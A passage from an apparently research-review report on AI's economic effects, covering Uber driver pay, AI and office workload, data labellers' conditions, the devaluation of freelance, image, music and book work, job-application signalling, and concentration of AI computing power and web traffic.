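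Dynamic pricing could have caused the longer waits by raising fares and putting passengers off. Uber could also have recruited too many drivers, as some drivers in the study believed. Waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit their numbers. Binns and colleagues say their study design cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the size of the workforce.

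The evidence about Uber's share of the fare is clearer because it comes directly from the new pricing. On average, Uber still took 25% of each trip's fare, which agrees with its public statements that its share has been stable. But it took more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and it tended to take a larger share of the expensive ones. For example, if Uber took £1 of a £10 fare and £12 of a £30 fare (invented figures), its average share per trip would be 25%, but it would keep £13 of the total £40, or 32.5%.

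Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trip time between two periods. The first period began in January 2020 and the second ended in October 2024, so some of the 38% rise may be inflation.

Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict, though perhaps only temporarily. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 was useless for predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Experienced drivers probably could no longer rely on what they had learned about when and where to work, but could then learn the new pattern.

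The sample is a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer their data. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, quotes a driver who now works 12 hours a day instead of 10 and says that tiredness makes him drive worse. One driver's account cannot show how common this is, but if others have also responded to lower hourly pay by working longer, their monthly earnings could look stable while their working conditions get worse.

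### Whether generative AI intensifies office work

Office workers often choose to use AI themselves, and the evidence is mixed on whether it makes their jobs easier. The largest experiment is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft. They randomly chose about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms to get access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Regular users spent at least two hours less on email each week. Time in meetings did not change significantly, probably because one person cannot shorten a meeting alone.

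Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company with about 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews for *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). They found that people who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues, and sent prompts during lunch or late in the evening, though the company had not told them to do any of this. Many enjoyed the new work at first but later felt stretched.

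The two studies are compatible, because a person can save two hours on email and fill them with something else. The experiment gives better evidence of what the software caused, because workers received it at random. The Berkeley study had no comparison group, and many employees of the small technology company it studied were probably enthusiastic about AI. But it examined the whole working day, and did so in 2025, when the tools could do more than the early version of Copilot used in the experiment.

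There is some evidence in national data that AI lengthens working hours. Wei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used American time diaries and found that after ChatGPT appeared, the working week grew by about three hours in occupations more exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. That is a surprisingly large effect for 2023, when few people used chatbots heavily at work, so some of it may reflect the recovery from the pandemic.

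AI can also create work for colleagues. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 40% said they had received AI-generated material in the past month that looked finished but was of little use. They estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp sells workplace training, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and respondents may have blamed AI for bad reports that colleagues wrote unaided. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8% of workers, including teachers who now had to check homework for cheating.

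Several studies have found that people enjoy working with AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI. Those with AI reported more excitement and less frustration, though the exercise lasted only a day. Kristine Olson and colleagues (2025) followed 263 clinicians at six American health systems who began using AI to write up their consultations. The share with symptoms of burnout fell from 52% to 39% in 30 days. The study had no control group, but the improvement is plausible because writing notes in the evening is a well-known cause of doctors' exhaustion.

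Monitoring may partly determine whether workers benefit from AI. In a 2022 OECD survey of workers in finance and manufacturing, about three in five AI users said AI made their jobs more enjoyable. But among those whose employers used AI to collect data on how they worked, more than half felt greater pressure to perform. A draft resolution from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE, 2026) similarly cites OECD evidence that AI can reduce physical strain and help people with disabilities, but warns against intrusive monitoring.

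### People who label data and moderate content

AI systems also depend on people whom users never see. Data labellers mark objects in images, rate chatbots' answers or sort examples of harmful text to train models to recognise it. Content moderators decide what a platform should remove, and companies can use their decisions to train automatic filters.

In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide for a safety filter. The workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, managers and other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers described lasting distress and said counselling was inadequate. Sama said it had offered individual and group sessions,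 and OpenAI said it had believed proper support was in place.

For a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, a Kenyan psychiatrist examined 144 former Facebook moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, with most cases severe. The moderators were seeking compensation, so the result does not show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Meta declined to comment on the case but said it requires contractors to provide counselling and round-the-clock support, and that moderators can blur images or view them in black and white.

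A broader survey of 213 moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) found lower rates, but over a quarter still had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed, as we would expect if the material caused the distress. However, the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot rule out that distressed moderators remember more of what they saw. Supportive colleagues seemed to reduce distress.

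Pay for data work varies widely. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by a technology workers' union and the campaign group TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said the same year that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. Developers have needed more expert knowledge as models have improved, so the Kenyan wages of 2021 do not represent the whole industry today, though they may still be typical of its lowest-paid work.

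Labellers' distress is easier to attribute to AI than warehouse injuries are, because the Kenyan team's labels were needed only to train a model. Much of Facebook's moderation would have been necessary without AI, and better filters could spare people from seeing the worst material. For both labellers and moderators, the employer decides the hours spent on such material, the amount of counselling and the pay.

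## The value of human creative and skilled work

AI can also lower the value of people's skills without any employer monitoring them or cutting their pay. A freelance illustrator whose commissions dry up has no manager and appears in no payroll data. This is the devaluation of human effort (subdomain 6.3 in the MIT scheme), and it can happen in three ways:

- *Substitution.* Buyers choose an AI image instead of hers.
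- *Crowding.* Some buyers would prefer her work, but they can't find it among the AI images.
- *Loss of signal.* A polished portfolio used to show that she had skill and had taken trouble. Now anyone can produce one, so clients stop relying on it.

The right remedy depends on why an artist is losing sales. Labels on AI images would help if buyers are looking for her work and can't tell which images are AI-made, but not if they already know the difference and prefer the cheaper picture.

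### Freelancers and translators

If AI is replacing human workers, the effect should appear early on freelance platforms, because clients hire by the job and can stop without dismissing anyone. Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on a leading platform for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

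The losses for individual freelancers look smaller. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing services on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less than those in less exposed occupations. Part of the difference may come from freelancers leaving the platform. If a fifth of the work disappears and a fifth of the freelancers leave, those who stay have as much work as before. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research in which some workers withdrew from a platform as demand fell.

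Experience did not protect people in the exposed occupations. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have fared worse. Experience helped more in work that AI complements. In fields such as machine learning, Ole Teutloff and colleagues found rising demand for skilled freelancers but falling demand for novices.

Some freelancers, such as web developers, completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT appeared, and the jobs that remained in categories exposed to AI tended to be more complex and better paid. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that AI-related posts on Upwork offered budgets about 52% higher than other posts of the same type and month. OpenAI and Upwork produced the report, and both benefit if freelancers think they can earn more with AI. The AI-related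 posts also asked for slightly more tasks, so the higher budgets may not mean higher hourly pay.

Translators have competed with machine translation for much longer. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translators' employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The pattern held when the researchers used an instrumental variable, a method that tries to isolate differences in use unrelated to local demand for translators. In a 2025 article about the research, they estimated that without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023.

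More recently, the number of translators has fallen outright. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that their share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their typical wages are consistently below those in the wider economy. These national trends have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI than the study of local markets.

### Markets for images

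In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied a large stock-image platform where businesses pay a subscription to use a set number of pictures. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated images and began doing so about six months later. For legal reasons, it kept AI images out of markets for pictures with brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used those markets as an unusually good comparison group for the rest.

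The table gives the changes from the seventh month after the announcement, relative to the brand-name markets.

| Monthly outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |

These percentages come from converting the published coefficients, which are logarithms. The paper's introduction gives smaller increases of 78% for new images and 39% for sales, apparently because it reports the logarithms as percentages without converting them.

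The platform labels AI images, so buyers knew what they were choosing. It also charges the same price for every image, so artists lost money through fewer sales rather than lower prices. The sellers who gained were mainly newcomers using AI. Buyers also gained, because the selection became more varied and a statistical measure of quality rose slightly. The artists who left seem to have been those whose pictures scored lower on that measure. In some small, specialised markets, AI images took over almost completely.

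Buyers switching to AI images on the platform cannot explain the whole decline, because sales of images made without AI had already fallen by about 13% between the announcement and the arrival of AI images. Goldberg and Lam think that artists left early and that buyers then had less to choose from. Some buyers may also have started generating their own pictures elsewhere.

Prices for creative work have fallen where they are free to change. *The Impact of Generative AI on Market Equilibrium* (2023) covers a Chinese platform for commissioned art, where the leak of an image generator suddenly made anime-style pictures much easier to produce than other kinds. Average prices for anime pictures fell by about half or more, but orders more than doubled and artists' total revenue rose by more than half.

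### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The most quoted figures on crowding come from the French music service Deezer. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer gave the same figures in October. In January 2025, it received about 10,000 such tracks a day.

AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) reports that 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks and have bots play each one a few times to collect royalties. If the 2025 rate of fraud still holds, people's real listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

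Upload counts reflect how cheap tracks are to make, while stream counts reflect how much people play them. AI tracks' large share of uploads overstates their importance, because much of the material is essentially spam, as Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public (2025). Their small share of streams may understate it. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the small share partly reflects its own policy, and its detector recognises only the output of certain tools. Each day's uploads also compete with decades of recordings, so even very popular new music would take some time to reach a large share of streams.

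Musicians do not seem to have stopped uploading. Deezer (2025) reported 50,000 AI tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of the total, which leaves about 97,000 other tracks. In April 2026 there were 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44%, which leaves about 95,000. Some of those other tracks may be AI tracks that the detector missed. A direct test of whether AI music crowds out human artists would compare how many listeners a new human artist reaches now with how many a similar artist reached in 2024. Upload and stream totals do not include that information.

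### Crowding among e-books

Researchers can study Amazon's e-book store more closely because they can obtain sales data for individual books. Monthly releases there rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but does not tell buyers, so books with and without such text compete in the same rankings.

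Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released since January 2023. In a fifth of them, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. These books each earned about half as much at launch as books with no detected AI text. Their share of sales nevertheless grew from almost nothing to about 20% by mid-2026, and the most successful one took in $643,000 in a year.

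Revenue per book from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres, even for books with no detected AI text. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35% and where AI text had spread latest and least. This comparison is fairer than one based on all sales in each quarter, which exaggerates the crowding. Over the whole period, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold and revenue only 9-fold, but the sample leaves out everything published before 2023, so it starts almost empty and later fills up with books whose sales have faded.

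Crowding would produce this pattern, but so might a change in readers' tastes, and eight genres are too few to tell which is responsible. Some of the loss is probably substitution too, but sales records cannot show whether a reader preferred the AI-written romance or never came across the human-written one.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reached a milder conclusion from a sample of more than 330,000 titles. They found AI text in more than half of 2025 releases, but authors who were active before ChatGPT have published more books since its release. A later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that these authors' output without AI has stayed stable. The two teams' findings are compatible because an author can keep publishing while earning less from each book.

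Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May 2026 that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The later version of their paper describes the gain only as modest. Either way, the gain is small for a market in which releases nearly tripled.

### Job applications that no longer show ability

An employer can learn from the effort behind a tailored job application even if its contents aren't useful. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that people's willingness to do a task can reveal their ability if the task is easier for able people. As an invented example, suppose a tailored application takes a good programmer $2 worth of time and a weak one $10 worth, and seeming capable is worth $5 to either. Only the good programmer will write one, so the employer can treat it as a sign of ability. Once a chatbot writes such applications for free,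 both programmers will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job post, for example whether the applicant had understood the task. Applications that were nearly identical to the worker's others got no credit for tailoring.

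Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. By 2024, the equivalent cut had fallen to about $15. Workers who spent longer on an application also used to produce better-tailored ones, but among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

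Galdin and Silbert then built a model to estimate how this changes who gets hired:

1. Each worker has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job. She chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the application, and effort is cheaper for abler workers.
2. The employer sees the bid, the application, and facts such as the worker's reputation score and country. From these the employer guesses her ability and then hires the applicant who seems the best value, or nobody.
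3. Using data from before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert worked backwards from each worker's bid and effort to the ability and cost that would make those choices sensible.
4. They simulated the same market with written applications that gave employers no information.

In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost work when employers relied more on price. Employers could not identify them in other ways, because reputation and the other visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

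The 19% and 14% figures are predictions for an extreme case, not observed changes. In the real market, tailoring kept more than half of its dollar value. Employers in the simulation also have no new way to judge applicants, such as a short test. Actual winning bids fell by nearly 5% after ChatGPT's release, close to the prediction, but the number of applications per job also doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself.

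Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans got the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. The tool made applications more tailored, especially those of workers who had written poor ones before. This helps good programmers who write poor English.

Across the whole market, the correlation between a tailored application and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the release of GPT-4 a month earlier may have contributed. Employers began to rely more on reputation scores, which favours established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages over about five months. This suggests that the market kept working, but it does not refute the simulation, because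 which workers got the jobs could have changed without affecting the totals.

### What people think when they know who made it

Several experiments have changed only what people believe about a work's origin, which separates their esteem for the work from its quality. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled each one as made by a person or by AI. Participants liked the pictures more, and judged them more profound and more valuable, when they believed a person had made them. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, non-experts preferred AI imitations of famous poets to the real poems, but gave any poem lower ratings when told that AI had written it.

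AI may also make human work seem better by contrast. In six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, C. Blaine Horton and colleagues (2023) found that participants thought art labelled as human-made was more creative when they compared it with art labelled as AI-made.

However, people may act differently when they have to pay than when they only give ratings. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) gave participants the start of a story by ChatGPT and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew ChatGPT had written it rated the story as less authentic, but they gave up as much money and time to read the ending as the others did. In the stock-image market, sales of images made without AI also fell by about a third, even though buyers could see the labels. A business that needs a picture of a petrol pump probably cares less about the artist than a collector does, so premiums for human-made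 work may survive mainly where buyers care who made it.

Any such premium depends on labels, because people often cannot tell the difference without them. In a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 97% failed to distinguish two AI songs from a human one, and 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. Deezer markets itself as the service that labels AI music, so it had an interest in the result. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, one in eight listeners would have passed by guessing at random, but only 3% passed, so the choice of songs may have misled people.

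### The volunteers of decomp.dev

People can lose esteem for their work without losing any pay. Hobbyists decompile video games, which means working backwards from a finished game to readable source code, to study old games, find glitches, and adapt the games to new machines. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, and the website decomp.dev tracked their projects with progress bars.

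On 15 October 2026, Luke Street, the creator of decomp.dev, announced that he was winding the site down. He switched off the public index and stopped accepting new projects, but kept the existing project pages (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

Street objects less to AI itself than to outsiders who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and gave little or nothing back. In a statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), he accepts that AI can speed up the work considerably when people use it well. The progress bars had kept volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but he wrote that they had since become "a hollow numbers game" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

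All three mechanisms seem to have operated here. AI versions replaced the volunteers' own, rushed projects crowded the index, and a full progress bar no longer showed that anyone understood the game. Yet the volunteers had no wages or sales to lose, so economic data would show no harm. Players have gained because more old games now run on modern computers, though Street says many quick versions barely work.

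The Python programming group Jazzband had a similar experience in March. It let every member change its shared code, but its founder, Jannis Leidel, decided this was no longer safe amid a flood of AI-generated contributions. Only one in ten such contributions meets a project's standards, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026).

The AI Incident Database could arguably record the end of decomp.dev's index. The event has a date and a public statement, and Koebler names GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that made decompilation easy. Street would probably have kept the index open without such models, so the case likely meets the but-for test. It is harder to decide whether losing a hobby site's index is a harm or an ordinary inconvenience, and an editor could reasonably decide either way. The AIAAIC Repository might accept the case more easily, as a controversy. But a record in either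 place would describe only Street's decision in October, and would miss the earlier months in which volunteers lost interest and any similar group that broke up without an announcement.

Professionals report this kind of loss as well as lost income. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified artists, most of whom strongly opposed using generative AI. The artists described more stress, fewer job opportunities, and pressure from clients and bosses to use the technology. Artists with strong views may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of what the harm is than of how common it is.

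### Cultural value

Researchers have no direct measure of what a culture gains or loses when AI produces more of its creative work, so they mostly measure variety, with conflicting results. Goldberg and Lam found that AI made the stock-image collection more varied overall, although the images made without AI became slightly less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories by people who had used AI for ideas got better ratings but resembled one another more.

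Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that already appear in a handful of other books. The average was 42% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37% for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19% for novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. The two kinds of bestseller differ much less from each other than either does from the literary novels, so writers of popular genre fiction were evidently borrowing heavily without AI.

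Similarity between works is a crude measure of their value, since readers of romance novels often want a familiar story and an unusual book can be bad. Sales and upload data also omit work that was never made, such as a novel that a discouraged writer did not begin. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding about established authors does not cover people who would have started writing after 2022. Beginning translators and illustrators often learned their trade through the simple commissions that AI now handles. A survey that asked the same young people every few years whether they still wrote, drew or translated would come closer to measuring this loss, because it would include those who gave up before selling anything.

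## Concentration of computing power, income and web traffic

When a business buys an AI-generated picture instead of hiring an illustrator, it keeps most of what it would have paid the illustrator, and the rest goes to the company that supplies the AI. Because only a few companies supply the best AI, this spending could centralise power (subdomain 6.1 in the MIT scheme).

At least six things could become concentrated: chips, data centres, models, profits, users and political influence. A company can lead in some of these without leading in all of them. For example, Anthropic develops some of the strongest models but owns very little of the hardware it uses, and a developer that releases its model for free can have millions of users but no profit.

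Political influence is the hardest of the six to measure, and researchers have no agreed unit for it. The US Justice Department tried to end the pollution lawsuit against xAI because the armed forces use Grok, which suggests that a company can win government support by supplying important technology. But one case cannot show how much influence AI companies have in general.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

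The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400, or 2,600. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with many small firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

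Because the index squares each firm's market share, large firms count for more, and a merger always raises the index. ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) gives the example of a market that scores 1,800. If a firm with 15% of the market merges with one that has 10%, their combined contribution rises from 325 (225 + 100) to 625, and the index rises to 2,100.

The same calculation is possible for AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip.

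| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared shares add up to about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. However, five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so most of this result comes from counting only five. Together, the five firms counted here used about 30% of the world's AI computing power, which was roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. If many small users shared the other 70%, the index would be around 200.

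The higher figure is more accurate for customers who need one of the very best models, because they have little choice outside the five. The lower figure covers everyone who uses AI chips, including companies that run their own small models. Competition authorities therefore define the market before they calculate a score. Even then, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a high score is a sign that a merger may reduce competition, not proof that customers have suffered.

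### Who owns AI computing power

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%.

Google's share adds 625 points to the index. If the other four split their 46% equally, they would add 529, so the index for ownership is at least about 1,150, which counts as moderately concentrated. The true figure is somewhat higher because their shares are not equal. Epoch AI works out these holdings from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and it compares chips by their rated speed, which can differ from their actual speed.

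Companies that own chips can influence who gets them when they are scarce. But a developer can expand its computing power quickly without owning chips. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power, and it had about 17 times as much at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. Developers also rent from their competitors. SpaceX, which makes Grok, now leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

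The gap in computing power is wider between countries than between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Google alone holds slightly more than the top of that range.

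*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 MW of power for its computers. It has roughly half as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so chips seem to be a bigger constraint than electricity.

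The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries, and could soon be out of date. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. It also estimates that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Horinger grows as expected and the doubling continues, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028, though China may well build a larger site elsewhere.

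### Cloud companies and AI laboratories

Competition authorities have looked closely at the ties between the companies that own the chips and the laboratories that rent them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships by January 2025 and were also developing their own AI models.

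The FTC's staff report on the inquiry, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes how part of the money returns to the investor. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers. The laboratory's engineers then adapt their software to the investor's chips, which makes switching clouds slow and expensive. The investor may also learn about the laboratory's technology while building a competing model. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said such deals could lock laboratories in and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

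These are descriptions of possible harm, not measurements of damage. The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported only part of the report, as the title of *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) indicates. The laboratories have also found other suppliers, which would be surprising if the early investors had locked them in tightly. OpenAI now rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic rents it from Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

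In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2025). British merger law applies when one company gains control of another or increases the control it has, and the CMA found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. Joel Bamford, a CMA director, stressed that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns (ITPro, *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*).

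### Large firms, owners and workers

AI could also concentrate income among the firms that use it. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, examined company data from 15 OECD countries and found that larger firms were more likely to adopt AI and other advanced technologies, and that differences in industry did not explain this. If AI makes the firms that use it more productive, the largest firms may increase their lead over smaller ones.

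However, AI may help small firms more once they adopt it. A start-up that uses AI to write code and answer customers can compete with fewer employees. An OECD paper described in Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* lists this among the ways AI could make it easier to enter a market, but notes that the effect depends on a firm's size and its access to data and computing power.

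Evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that AI benefited large firms most. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina and colleagues, measured American firms' investment in AI in the 2010s from their employees' CVs and their job adverts. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products. This growth occurred mostly among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. But using AI in those years meant hiring scarce specialists, whom large firms could more easily afford. Small firms can now subscribe to a chatbot cheaply, so the pattern may not have lasted.

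AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, which is separate from inequality of pay among workers. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini found that when a region's AI innovation doubled, the share of its income going to workers fell by 0.5% to 1.6%, a small effect on a share that averaged 52%. The study tracked where people develop AI, not where firms use it, and its data go back to 2000, so it covers mostly older kinds of AI.

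### How the gains divide between countries

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published in March, uses an economic model to predict how much countries will gain from AI. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. If those rates lasted ten years, average real income would be about 1% higher than without AI in the country that gained least and about 10% higher in the country that gained most.

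In this scenario every country gains, but the gap between them grows. A country that adopts little AI still benefits because it can import goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. But it risks losing sales in the industries where AI matters most, as foreign competitors cut their costs. Filippucci and colleagues conclude that a country cannot stay competitive by relying on cheap imports instead of adopting AI itself. These figures are all forecasts that depend on assumptions about how fast each country will adopt AI and how much work AI can do.

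Data on how people use AI suggest that the gains are very unequal within poorer countries too. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) calculated an index of how concentrated the value of AI use is. In developing economies the index is close to 1, meaning a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value. High-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, and in many countries the figure is falling.

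Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI now saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. This figure is what employers would pay for those hours, and doesn't measure extra income. The time saved could lead to higher wages, higher profits, lower prices or longer breaks for workers, and usage data can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Web publishers and AI summaries

Web publishing shows more directly who gains and who loses. News sites earn money from adverts and subscriptions when people visit, and many visitors arrive from Google. Since 2024 Google has placed AI-generated summaries above many of its search results. The summaries draw on publishers' pages, but readers who find their answer in a summary have less reason to click through to those pages.

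For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

The gap probably overstates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that can be answered in a sentence or two, and many people would not have clicked on a result for those anyway. Only about 18% of the searches had a summary. Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, they would have reduced clicks on ordinary results across all searches by about 8%. The reduction may be larger now, since Google has expanded the feature. It would be much larger for sites that answer simple questions than for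 sites that people visit by name.

Google disputed Pew's method. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable over the previous year, although some sites had lost visitors and others gained them. She published no figures. Even if she is right, news sites could have lost heavily while forums and video sites gained.

The OECD's software treats the losses as established. OECD's *Google AI Search Reduces Media Traffic and Revenue, Prompting Publisher Backlash* (2026) names Reddit, *USA Today*, Politico, *The Economist* and Reuters among the companies affected, and reports that some publishers are considering blocking Google's AI crawlers, the programs that collect their pages. Another entry from the same month, OECD's *Google's AI-Generated Search Summaries Harm French Media Traffic and Revenue* (2026), followed the launch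 of the summaries in France. An older entry, OECD's *Google AI Overviews decimate independent website traffic* (2025), mentions that Google disputes the general claim, but the entry relies on publishers and experts who support it.

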